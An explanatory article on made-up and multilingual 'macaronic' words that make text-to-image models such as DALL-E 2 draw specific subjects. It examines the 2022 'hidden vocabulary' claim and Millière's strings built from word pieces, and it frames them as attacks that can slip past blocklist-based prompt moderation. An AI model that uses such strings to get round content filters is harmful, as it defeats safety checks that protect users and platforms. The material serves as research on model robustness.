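# Text-based adversarial attacks on image generators and made-up words that trigger visual concepts

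## How a prompt becomes an image and what counts as a text attack

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most prompts are ordinary language, such as "a red cube" or "a bird on a branch", but strings that mean nothing to a human reader sometimes also produce pictures of a specific thing. For example, DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, drew birds for the words *Apoploe vesrreaitais*. A nonce string is a made-up word or phrase used as a prompt or as part of one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) treated nonce strings as a kind of adversarial attack, which is an input built to mislead a model. His practical worry was that, if nonce strings work reliably, a service that moderates prompts by checking them against a list of forbidden words may fail to stop them.

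In most current generators, a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), and an image model uses those vectors to guide how it turns random noise into a picture. A vector that represents text or an image is called an embedding. Nothing checks whether the prompt consists of real words unless the developer adds a separate filter.

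### From letters to tokens

A tokenizer can split even a plain word into pieces. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the example of the prompt "a red cube", which becomes four tokens: "a", "red", "cu" and "be". They estimate that the tokenizer of T5, a language model that several generators use as a text encoder, splits about 32% of the words in a standard collection of image captions.

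CLIP, the text encoder of DALL-E 2 and the early Stable Diffusion models, splits text using byte pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE to translation, where models had a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words but met words outside it.

The algorithm starts from single characters, plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts which two neighbouring symbols occur together most often in the training text, fuses them into one new symbol, counts again, and goes on for as many merges as the developer has chosen. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy case with a training text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges come out of it, in this order:

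- "r" joins the end mark
- "l" joins "o"
- "lo" joins "w"
- "e" joins "r" with its end mark

To split a new word, the program breaks it into characters and applies the same merges. "Low", which was in the training text, becomes the single piece "low" and the end mark. "Lower", which was not, becomes "low" and "er", and the invented word "lowider" becomes "low", "i", "d" and "er".

This is why an unknown word almost never reaches the model as a blank. A system with a fixed list of whole words has to fall back on a dictionary or a placeholder for any word outside the list. BPE at worst splits the word into single characters, each with its own vector. The rare exceptions are characters missing from the training text and fragments that occurred only inside a larger piece, as "safeguar" occurred only inside "safeguard". Sennrich and colleagues found no such fragments in their tests.

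They also had reason to think the pieces would carry meaning. Of 100 rare words from their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a competent translator could work out most of the hundred from their parts. A model that has seen many such words can usually interpret a rare but real word correctly by treating it as a sum of familiar parts. It treats a made-up string the same way, and Millière suspected that BPE might explain some or all of the 2022 bird string's effect.

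### From tokens to a place among pictures

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to place an image and its caption close together in a shared vector space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data, 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. The researchers searched for half a million words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate the data.

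In training, each batch of N image-caption pairs gives N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. One encoder turns the images into vectors, and the other does the same for the captions. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors in real pairings point in similar directions and those in false pairings point in different directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings per batch.

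They first tried to have a model predict the exact words of each caption, but gave this up because it was slow. Matching whole captions to images is easier, and it rewards any clue in the text that helps pick out the right image. It never requires the encoder to tell meaningful text from gibberish. Captions on the internet contain odd names, typing errors and foreign words, and the encoder has to make use of these too. The space has no point reserved for meaningless text, so every string that the tokenizer can split lands somewhere among the captions and pictures.

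The usual measure of how near two embeddings lie is cosine similarity, which is also what CLIP's training raises for real pairs and lowers for false ones. For two vectors u and v it is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

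Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder had only two dimensions and gave "bird" the vector (4, 3), "house" the vector (−3, 4) and some nonce string the vector (6, 8). The lengths are 5, 5 and 10. Then:

- nonce string and "bird": (6 × 4 + 8 × 3) / (10 × 5) = 48/50 = 0.96
- nonce string and "house": (6 × (−3) + 8 × 4) / (10 × 5) = 14/50 = 0.28
- "bird" and "house": (4 × (−3) + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0

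The made-up string's vector points in almost the same direction as the vector for "bird". It is twice as long, but length does not affect the similarity, and the calculation does not use the string's spelling. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a string can be slightly similar to many things at once. A high similarity also only suggests what a generator will draw, because the image model works from the vectors themselves and does not compute this number.

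Most of the well-known work on nonce strings dates from 2022 and from CLIP-based models, and text encoders have changed since. According to Spingarn and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders, FLUX.1 combines T5 with one, and the version of FLUX.2 that they tested takes its embeddings from Qwen3, a large language model. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images as input, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on the previous model, gives one reason for preferring this type of encoder, which is that its language and visual spaces are already aligned. CLIP was trained for the same purpose. In all these designs, the developers train the text encoder separately and then freeze it, so its output for an odd string is fixed before the image model uses it.

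Spingarn and colleagues tested how much of the encoder's output the image model uses by removing context from the embeddings. They replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors across unrelated sentences. The simplest version averaged each token regardless of which word it was part of. A second version used only sentences in which the tokens formed the same word, and the richest version also required that word to be at the same position. They then had another model compare the resulting images with those from the full embeddings. The richest version did about as well as the full embeddings, even on prompts about counting and spatial relations. The simplest version was often enough for simple prompts but failed on harder ones, partly because it can't distinguish words such as "housework" and "workhouse", which contain the same two tokens.

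If image models rely mainly on a representation of each word that the encoder has merged from its pieces, the effect of a made-up word may depend heavily on how the encoder merges pieces that have never appeared together before. The experiment does not show how the encoder does this. Spingarn and colleagues excluded the misspellings and rare words in one of their test sets because the generators often failed on them even with the full embeddings.

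### From noise to a picture

The image model in most of these systems is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Stable Diffusion is based on. One network learns to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers and to expand them again. A second network receives compressed training images with random noise mixed in, along with the embeddings of their captions, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program fills a grid with random numbers, uses the second network to predict the noise in it, and removes some of that noise. It repeats the prediction and removal for tens or hundreds of steps, then expands the result to full size.

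The text enters through cross-attention, which runs at several layers of the second network in every step:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query, which is a row of Q. Each token supplies a key and a value, a row each of K and V, whether it comes from a nonce string or an ordinary word like "cube". Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of region and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one. The region then receives a mix of the tokens' values in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image models, describes the outcome as a soft alignment between parts of the text and parts of the image. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), where the prompt includes a cat and a bird,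 the weights for "bird" are high where the bird is. Qwen-Image-2.0 and other newer models run text and image through the network in a single stream, but the tokens still act on the picture through their vectors.

One more step makes the text count for more. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a diffusion model that sometimes received a condition c (in their case a class of object, such as a breed of dog) and sometimes received nothing. When generating, they ran it both ways at each step and combined the two noise predictions:

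ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the condition, ε(z) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. If the two predictions for some value are 0.5 and 0.3, and w is 2, the combined prediction is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Guidance has increased the condition's effect on the prediction from 0.2 to 0.6. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual images but reduced the variety among them. They showed this on class labels, but the method carried over to text, and the textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) presents it as a standard way of conditioning on a prompt.

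For a nonce string, "without the condition" means with an empty prompt. If the string pushes the picture even slightly towards birds, guidance multiplies the push. Every run starts from fresh noise, so when several runs of one string all show birds, the string is likely to be responsible. But guidance also makes the pictures for any prompt more alike, and some of the consistency that people report for nonce strings may come from the guidance setting.

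DALL-E 2 had an extra stage called the prior, described in the paper that introduced the model, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). The prior turns the caption into a CLIP *image* embedding, and a decoder then draws a picture from that embedding. According to the summary in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the decoder also receives the caption and applies guidance, and two more networks enlarge its picture from 64 pixels a side to 256 and then to 1,024. The prior is meant to supply the embedding of a plausible picture whatever the caption is. This may have helped made-up words produce clean, definite images in DALL-E 2, though nobody seems to have isolated the prior's effect.

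### What makes a prompt an attack

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification. An attacker adds a small, carefully computed change to a photograph, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong, while a person sees no difference. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so many changes are too small to see.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there is nothing between one character and another. A reader can generally see when a character has changed, although some invisible characters alter a text without altering its look. Researchers therefore define the attack as a search among similar sentences, called neighbours. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), the attacker starts from a sentence S and searches its set of neighbours N(S) for the sentence S′ that maximises a loss L(f(S′)),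 where f is the model. The loss might be the distance that the embedding has moved. The neighbours are usually the sentences within a small Levenshtein distance of S, which is the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other.

The main difficulty is choosing neighbours that keep the same meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier group who found that 56.5% of their whole-token replacements had changed the meaning of the sentence. Changing a single letter can also change the meaning. If someone changes "boat" to "goat", the generator is right to draw a goat.

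A nonce string fits this scheme badly because there is no sentence S from which it departs. Counting the edits between it and "bird" would mean little, since nearly every letter would change. A made-up word also has no correct picture, so the model cannot draw the wrong one. Millière accepted that such strings are not adversarial examples in the traditional sense. He counted them as attacks in a broader sense, because somebody has crafted an input that looks meaningless and innocent to people but produces a specific kind of image. This definition seems reasonable, but it requires the string to produce that kind of image reliably. A generator draws something for any string, so one picture of a bird proves very little.

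Text attacks can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack is meant to produce a chosen concept, such as butterflies, while an untargeted attack is meant only to make the image depart from the prompt. Untargeted attacks are easier because there are many more ways to make an image depart from the prompt than to make it show a chosen concept.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internal values, including its embeddings and the gradients that show how a change in the input would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and look at the images. The two categories can overlap because CLIP's weights are public. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that an attacker can develop an attack on CLIP alone and then use it against a larger system that contains CLIP. An effect that survives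 the move from one model to another is said to transfer.

Text attacks take four forms. Nonce strings, or made-up words, are mostly used for targeted attacks, and a person can invent them by hand with only black-box access. Altered spellings either keep a real word recognisable, as "buterfly" does, or swap a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet, and much of the work on them is untargeted. Optimised strings come from an automatic search for tokens that bring the embedding or the image close to a target. They tend to look like gibberish, and the search is easiest with white-box access. The fourth form uses ordinary words to describe a thing without naming it, such as "what a caterpillar turns into" for a butterfly.

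All four exploit associations that a model already has from its ordinary training. Later training can add new ones. Textual Inversion, for example, fits a pseudo-word to a few pictures of an object. In backdoor attacks, such as those in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker alters a model's weights so that certain prompts produce images the attacker has chosen.

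## The claim that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary

The bird string comes from a short paper that Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis, of the University of Texas, released in May 2022. They reported that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary of absurd-looking words, each standing for something the model could draw. They also reported that people could read some of these words in the gibberish that appeared in the model's pictures. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because *Apoploe vesrreaitais* could make DALL-E 2 draw birds even if the gibberish in its pictures were no guide to which strings will work. Most of the argument in 2022 was about the second claim.

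### Reading words off the pictures

DALL-E 2 spelled badly. When a prompt called for writing, it often drew strings of letters that looked like a language but were not one. Its developers suspected that CLIP embeddings do not record spelling precisely. They thought byte pair encoding (BPE) made the problem worse, because the model can only learn to write a token by seeing it written out in its training images.

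Daras and Dimakis made use of this weakness. They asked for a picture that would contain text, for instance by adding "with subtitles" to the end of the prompt, then typed out whatever text appeared and submitted it as a new prompt. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that many of the letters were distorted, so typing them out took some judgement.

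Daras and Dimakis got two pieces of gibberish text from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". When they used each one as a prompt, *Vicootes* produced images of vegetables and *Apoploe vesrreaitais* produced images of birds. A prompt for two whales talking about food gave *Wa ch zod rea*, which produced images of seafood. They thought the whales were discussing their dinner and the farmers were discussing the birds that bother their vegetables.

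The farmers example is weaker evidence than it looks. If the text in a picture expresses what the picture is about, using that text as a prompt should produce vegetables, or at least farming. The string that worked best produced birds, which are connected to the picture only by a story about pests. A similar story could have explained rain or tractors, since farmers talk about those too.

The two researchers also combined strings. *Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons* produced bugs in about half of its pictures and various other animals in the rest. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds with bugs in their beaks. This may not show that the strings combine grammatically, because "eating" is an ordinary English word and a picture of a bird eating will often have a bug in it anyway. An obvious control would be to replace the bug phrase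 with random letters and keep the rest of the prompt, but it isn't clear that anyone tried it.

In another test, they put the bird string into prompts for a particular style, such as a painting or a cartoon. The images usually showed birds but sometimes showed flying insects. The English word "bird" does not produce insects in such prompts, so the string may correspond to a looser concept, such as "small thing that flies".

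Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the method often failed. Many transcribed strings produced pictures unrelated to the original request, and finding strings that gave consistent results took a lot of experimentation. They published few numbers. According to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, even for the bird string they reported getting birds and other flying creatures in most attempts without specifying how many attempts they made.

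### Attempts to repeat the results

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the whales example and described the results on Twitter. According to IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, his first pictures contained no readable text, so he kept generating more until one did. The text was *Evve waeles*, which Hilton concluded was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He also concluded that Daras had been lucky when the text from his whale picture produced food. Adding "3D render" to some other strings also changed what they produced. But Hilton granted that the bird string returned birds every time.

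Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, took a similar position in a Twitter thread. He accepted the effect of the bird string but called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. DALL-E 2 assembles letter shapes into something roughly like the requested text, so each attempt at the same request yields a different "secret word". He regarded these words as random strings but argued that a random string can point to a consistent region of the embedding space.

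If Bach is right, letters that have nothing to do with DALL-E 2's pictures should also produce consistent images. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tried this once. In AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, she describes prompting DALL-E 2 with *wltlttf*, a garbled paint name from a much older neural network, and getting a crisp, identifiable set of pictures. Clear pictures alone, then, do not distinguish DALL-E 2's gibberish from any other gibberish. Her tests of text from the pictures themselves had mixed results:

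| What Shane asked for | Text she copied from the picture | What that text produced |
|---|---|---|
| A message in tea leaves | *Te at Ecnge* | Cups of tea, tea plants and a stork |
| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | *crammmuts* | Food, often in small round pieces or in bowls |
| A list of common mammals | *cnlomeno* | Grand architecture |
| A list of common mammals | *Callmas* | Snails, pine cones and walnuts |
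| A robot saying something profound about language | *Leotunqualon* and *Loclaque* | Invertebrates and food |

Shane said her experiments were far from systematic, but she guessed that the text is not random. Some of it is plainly misspelling. The list of mammals also contained *Commmals* and *Almals*, which look like attempts at "common" and "mammals". If DALL-E 2 misspells a word from the prompt, and the misspelling still shares some tokens with the original, using the misspelling as a prompt will sometimes produce the original subject. The text would then be connected to the prompt without any hidden vocabulary. This explanation would fit *Evve waeles* and *Te at Ecnge* well, but it would not account for the birds, which nobody had asked for.

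Food also appears rather often in these results, even for prompts unrelated to food. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a possible reason. It identifies ten "default images" in Midjourney, a different generator, and attributes these similar pictures, which recur across different prompts, to gaps in the model's knowledge. Nobody seems to have checked whether DALL-E 2 tended to produce food when it couldn't interpret a prompt. If it did, getting seafood from *Wa ch zod rea* would be poor evidence that the string meant anything.

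Bach's claim about random strings was not properly measured until *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026), which used a different CLIP-based model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser generated 16 pictures for each of 354 strings and found the closest match to each picture among all 5,664. A string's score is the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same string. If the strings had no effect, the score would be about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures share a given picture's string.

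The 100 random pronounceable strings averaged 0.21, and 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants averaged 0.14. So meaningless text does make pictures more alike, as Bach thought. But a minority of strings accounts for most of this effect, and at least half of the consonant strings scored zero. Only two pronounceable strings and one consonant string had a perfect score. Both pronounceable ones already existed, and one of them, *coxen*, is part of the name of an Australian bird, Coxen's fig-parrot.

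Someone who tries enough strings is likely to find one that gives consistent pictures, even if such strings are rare. If 2% of strings give highly consistent pictures, a person who tries 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The 2% is a rough figure from a small sample on another model, but it suggests that luck could explain finding one excellent string after a lot of experimentation.

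### The tokens that the string shares with bird names

Luck does not explain why this string produces birds and not butterflies. Millière suspected BPE because the tokenizer may split *apoploe* into "apo", "plo" and "e". Swifts belong to the family Apodidae and weavers to the family Ploceidae, and CLIP's tokenizer splits those names so that they begin with "apo" and "plo" respectively. If so, the made-up string starts with the first tokens of two bird-family names.

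This is more plausible than it may sound. BPE keeps frequent words whole, probably including "apology", so the token "apo" appears mainly in rarer words. A fair share of those may be scientific names in the captions of bird photographs. Training could then lead the encoder to associate both "apo" and "plo" with birds, so the two tokens would push the embedding in the same direction.

Aaron Snoswell reviewed the possible explanations in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, but reported no tests of his own. He found the Latin connection plausible, thought tokens could be an important factor, and considered "garbage in, garbage out", since DALL-E 2 draws something for any prompt. None of these explanations seemed complete to him, because removing single characters from the strings appeared to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways, and the strings did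 not reliably combine into coherent scenes. He also warned that few people had access to DALL-E 2 and that the pictures they shared on Twitter were hand-picked.

The strings' failure to combine counts against the idea of a vocabulary, but not against Millière's account, which never implied that they would behave like words in a sentence. The effect of removing characters may support his account. Deleting the first "p" from *Apoploe* removes the token "apo", and a single deletion can change how BPE splits the rest of a word. It is unknown whether the pictures changed when the tokens did.

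A more serious problem is that people looked for bird names only after seeing the birds. Biology has thousands of Latin family names, so if the string had produced beetles, somebody might well have found two beetle families whose names start with the right letters. Millière's account also doesn't explain *vesrreaitais*, which makes up more than half of the string's letters. He offered it only as a possible and perhaps partial explanation.

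An experimenter could test it by comparing several kinds of string:

- "apo" and "plo" followed by random tokens
- the original string with a letter or two changed so that "apo" and "plo" no longer come out as tokens
- *vesrreaitais* alone
- random strings of the same length

People who did not know which string had produced which picture would then count the birds. If the tokens are responsible, birds should still appear when the string has a new ending, but mostly disappear when a changed letter breaks up "apo" and "plo". If the string works as a whole, like a word, a new ending should reduce the number of birds much more than a small misspelling does.

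This would show why the string produces birds, but the vocabulary claim is also about where such strings come from. To test that, someone would have to collect the writing from many pictures on many subjects and transcribe it without knowing the subjects. They would then use each string as a prompt and check whether it produces its original subject more often than the others, counting every failure.

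Nobody appears to have published either test. Shane's trials come closest to testing the vocabulary claim, but they involve only a handful of strings. Millière's own experiments give his account some indirect support. He found that macaronic prompting, in which he joined pieces of real words from several languages, was significantly more reliable than copying gibberish from pictures.

### Whether the string lies near "bird"

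Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP's embedding of the bird string lies close to its embedding of "bird". This is compatible with Millière's account, because shared tokens would be a reason for the two embeddings to be close.

The conjecture adds little by itself, because if a string reliably produces birds, its embedding must lie somewhere that the rest of the system turns into images of birds. It would be easy to check whether that place is close to the word "bird", at least in a public version of CLIP, by ranking a few thousand nouns by their cosine similarity to the string. The ranking matters more than the similarity for "bird" alone, because a similarity of, say, 0.7 means little without the scores for words like "house" and "spoon". If "bird" ranked near the top, the conjecture would be right, but the string could still be close to "bird" by chance.

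The flying insects suggest a slightly different picture, in which the string lies between two concepts. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, studied what Stable Diffusion draws from such points. They paired up 1,000 common nouns at random and mixed the embeddings of each pair, A and B:

e = r e_A + (1 − r) e_B

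Here r is the share of A in the mixture. They generated ten pictures from each mixture and used CLIP to detect which of the two concepts appeared. At r = 0.5, both concepts appeared together in at least two pictures for 62% of the pairs. For 86% of the pairs, each concept appeared in at least two pictures, but not necessarily the same ones. When A made up only a fifth of the mixture, B always appeared, and A still appeared for 31% of the pairs.

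A string whose embedding lies mostly towards birds and partly towards insects could therefore behave much as the bird string did. The bug phrase, which produced bugs half the time and other animals the rest, might have an embedding nearer the middle of those for several kinds of animal. This is only an analogy, since Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the embeddings of real nouns and did not examine the strings from 2022. But it shows that a string needn't have one definite meaning to produce recognisable pictures.

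The bird string is the best-supported part of the 2022 claim, because Hilton, who doubted most of the rest, also got birds from it every time. The gibberish in the pictures probably has some connection to the prompts, but garbled spelling would account for much of that. "Vocabulary" implies many strings with stable meanings, but Daras and Dimakis had one reliable string, one that worked half the time and a few anecdotes. Millière thought the term might be misleading. He did not consider the method a particularly concerning way around prompt filters, since it offers no reliable way to find a string for a chosen subject. The method also depended on copying gibberish from generated images, and newer generators such as Qwen-Image produce much less of it because they can write legible text.

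## Made-up words built from pieces of several languages

Copying gibberish out of pictures gives no control over the subject. Millière wanted to start from the subject, so he took words for one thing in several languages, joined pieces of them into a new word and gave it to DALL-E 2. He called this macaronic prompting, after the traditional term for mixing languages. He wanted words that a reader would take for nonsense, unlike the mixed-language words of ordinary speech, which are meant to be understood. In Pakistan, for example, speakers combine English nouns with Urdu suffixes.

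### Four words for birds

His main example, *uccoisegeljaros*, combines pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds". DALL-E 2 drew birds when given the word as a prompt.

| Piece | Word it comes from | Letters left out |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | *uccelli* (Italian) | elli |
| oise | *oiseaux* (French) | aux |
| gel | *Vögel* (German) | vö |
| jaros | *pájaros* (Spanish) | pá |

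Millière describes the pieces as tokens of the four words, so the cuts presumably match how CLIP's tokenizer splits those words. If the tokenizer splits the made-up word into the same tokens, the text encoder receives four pieces that appeared in captions about birds during its training.

The pieces may not stay intact when the made-up word is tokenized. Byte pair encoding (BPE) runs its merges on the whole string, with no information about where Millière joined the pieces, so letters on either side of a join can merge. "Co" is a very common pair in English, so the last letter of *ucc* may well merge with the first letter of *oise*, which would break up both pieces. CLIP's tokenizer also marks the end of a word, so the *gel* that ends the German *Vögel* is a different token, with a different vector, from a *gel* in the middle of a longer string. *Jaros* is the most likely to stay intact,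 because it ends both the Spanish word and the made-up one. Millière marks the language of each piece but does not report how the tokenizer splits the finished string. The tokenizer is public, so this would be easy to check.

### Why foreign pieces lead to birds

CLIP can link words from different languages to the same concept without being trained to translate, because people caption photographs in their own languages. If similar photographs have captions containing *uccelli* and "birds", training moves both captions towards the same part of the embedding space. The tokens that make up *uccelli* may then pick up some of the association with birds, as "apo" and "plo" may have done.

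Most of the pieces must have other associations too ("gel" is an English word, for instance), but all four are associated with birds, and several weak hints can add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of all captions are about birds, but 10% of captions containing any given piece are. One piece then raises the odds of birds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If the four pieces counted as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 11⁴, or 14,641, to about 148:1 in favour of birds. The encoder does not literally do this calculation, but if it combines hints in a roughly similar way, strings with pieces from more languages should work better. Nobody seems to have tested this.

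The explanation also requires that the training data contained enough foreign captions. OpenAI has not released the data behind CLIP or DALL-E 2, but the data behind Stable Diffusion came from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION-5B has 2.32 billion English captions, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that ten languages, most of them European or East Asian, make up 56% of the multilingual part. These figures probably overstate the amount of foreign text somewhat, since one of the paper's random examples from the multilingual part is "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan".

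A more direct approach is to give a model whole foreign words and look at what it draws. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, did this for 193 everyday nouns in seven languages, with ten pictures per word. They then compared the pictures for each translated word with the pictures for the English word:

Xc = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here n is the number of pictures per word, aᵢ is the embedding of a picture for the translation, bⱼ is the embedding of a picture for the English word, and sim is their cosine similarity. With ten pictures per word, Xc is the average of 100 comparisons.

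DALL-E 2 drew much the same things for Spanish and German nouns as for English ones. Its average score was 0.55 for Spanish and 0.54 for German, compared with 0.61 for English pictures compared with each other and 0.36 for Hebrew, which all the models handled poorly. Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained mainly on English, dropped further, from 0.69 for English to 0.46 for Spanish and 0.40 for German. Saxon and Wang did not test French or Italian.

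Results for the original CLIP are less encouraging. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) tested how often it chose the right label for a photograph from as many as 1,000 options. Its accuracy was 63% with English labels, but averaged only 9% across 16 other well-resourced languages. Guessing would give about 0.1%, and the test excluded foreign labels identical to the English ones, so the model did recognise some foreign words. Many of the labels are much more specialised than "bird", and the 16 languages include Chinese, so accuracy is probably higher than 9% for common German or Spanish words. Still, a person making macaronic strings for a CLIP-based model can't assume that it will recognise a given foreign word.

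Neither study shows that a *fragment* of a foreign word has the same effect as the whole word, though one accidental result comes close. Fraser made the string *skogum* from English sound clusters, but it contains *skog*, the Swedish word for "forest". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew forests and other nature scenes so consistently that the string got a perfect score. Fraser disqualified it because the model seemed to be translating it, but that makes it a success for macaronic prompting, and on a different model from Millière's. But it is only one string, and *skog* is a complete word, unlike *ucc* and *jaros*.

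### Pieces that cut across tokens

Millière also cut the bird words without regard to token boundaries. He reports that *voiscellpajaraux* and *oisvogajaro* worked just as well as *uccoisegeljaros*. In *oisvogajaro*, *ois* comes from French, *vog* from German and *ajaro* from Spanish. If the tokenizer splits the German word *Vogel* before the "g", *vog* includes one letter of the token *gel*.

This is a problem for the simplest token-based explanation, that a string works because it contains intact tokens from real words. If that were true, badly cut strings should do clearly worse. But Millière shows only four pictures for each of the three bird strings, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

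Tokens can also matter when a made-up word doesn't keep them intact. Captions contain related forms, such as the singular *pájaro* and *oiseau*, as well as misspellings. The tokenizer may split each of these differently, so that the encoder learns the same bird words from several sets of tokens. *Ajaro* is the Spanish singular without its first letter, so the encoder may handle it like a typing error. The encoder also interprets each token in the context of its neighbours, and an odd sequence of tokens might still resemble the sequence for a familiar word.

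The strings probably work through their tokens, because the model receives nothing else, but these tokens may differ from those in the original words. Researchers could test whether the original tokens matter by tokenizing many strings and checking whether those that keep more of the original tokens produce more birds.

### Other subjects

Millière made strings for various other subjects. The breakdown below splits each string by its spelling, and a letter where two pieces meet sometimes fits either one.

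| Subject | Made-up word | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | *farpapmaripterling* | *far*falla, *pap*illon, *marip*osa, Schmet*terling* |
| Lizard | *eidelucertlagarzard* | *Eide*chse, *lucert*ola, *lagar*to, lé*zard* |
| Rabbit | *coniglapkaninc* | *conig*lio, *lap*in, *Kaninc*hen |
| Cliff | *falaiscoglieklippantilado* | *falai*se, *scoglie*ra, *Klipp*e, ac*antilado* |
| Plane | *avflugzereo* | *av*ion, *Flugz*eug, a*ereo* |
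| Education | *educbildacion* | *éduc*ation, *Bild*ung, educ*ación* |
| Exasperation | *exaspenttausacion* | *exasp*ération, *Enttäus*chung, exasper*ación* |

The made-up word for butterflies is some of the best evidence that the model learned something from foreign captions, because the four European words for "butterfly" look nothing like each other or like the English word. The one for lizards is weaker evidence, because the English word also ends in *zard*.

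The abstract cases are weaker still. An English speaker could probably guess *educbildacion*, which starts with the first four letters of "education" and ends almost the same way. A model trained only on English captions might draw a classroom for it too. *Exaspenttausacion* can be guessed in the same way, and its German piece comes from a word that means "disappointment". Millière shows that string only inside the prompt "A man in a state of exaspenttausacion", which already calls for a man showing some strong feeling or condition. Testing whether the string adds exasperation in particular would require comparing the pictures with those for "A man in a state of" followed by random letters.

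### Macaronic words in English sentences

The strings can also replace nouns in English prompts, which Millière says works "with some success". Discover Magazine's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators* describes DALL-E 2's output for "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art" as a lizard devouring a butterfly. *Maripofarterling*, another butterfly string, combines Spanish, Italian and German pieces. Another prompt was "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", whose last word combines German, French, Italian and Spanish words for a firefighter.

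These examples are more convincing than the 2022 prompt in which one gibberish phrase was "eating" another. Each macaronic string had already produced its subject on its own, and nothing in the English words suggests a firefighter. But the examples don't show that the model used the grammar to determine which animal was eating the other. Lizards eat insects, so a model that picked up only a lizard, a butterfly and a meal would probably draw the same scene. Matsuhira and colleagues noticed something similar when they mixed the embeddings of two nouns without a sentence to connect them. The two things tended to appear side by side if they are often photographed together. A better test of grammar would be to swap the two strings and see whether the butterfly eats the lizard, although image models may fail at that even in plain English.

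A string that works poorly alone will probably work poorly in a sentence too. Saxon and Wang tried a few longer prompts, such as "a bird using a keyboard in the snow", in English, Spanish and Japanese. When a model could not draw one of the things from its name alone, it also left that thing out of the longer scene.

Sentences give a reader more clues, since "eating" and "lands on" remain in plain English. Millière thought most people would still struggle to guess the lizard scene. A blocklist would not catch the prompt because its made-up nouns match no entry, so he suggested checking prompts against a list of known words instead.

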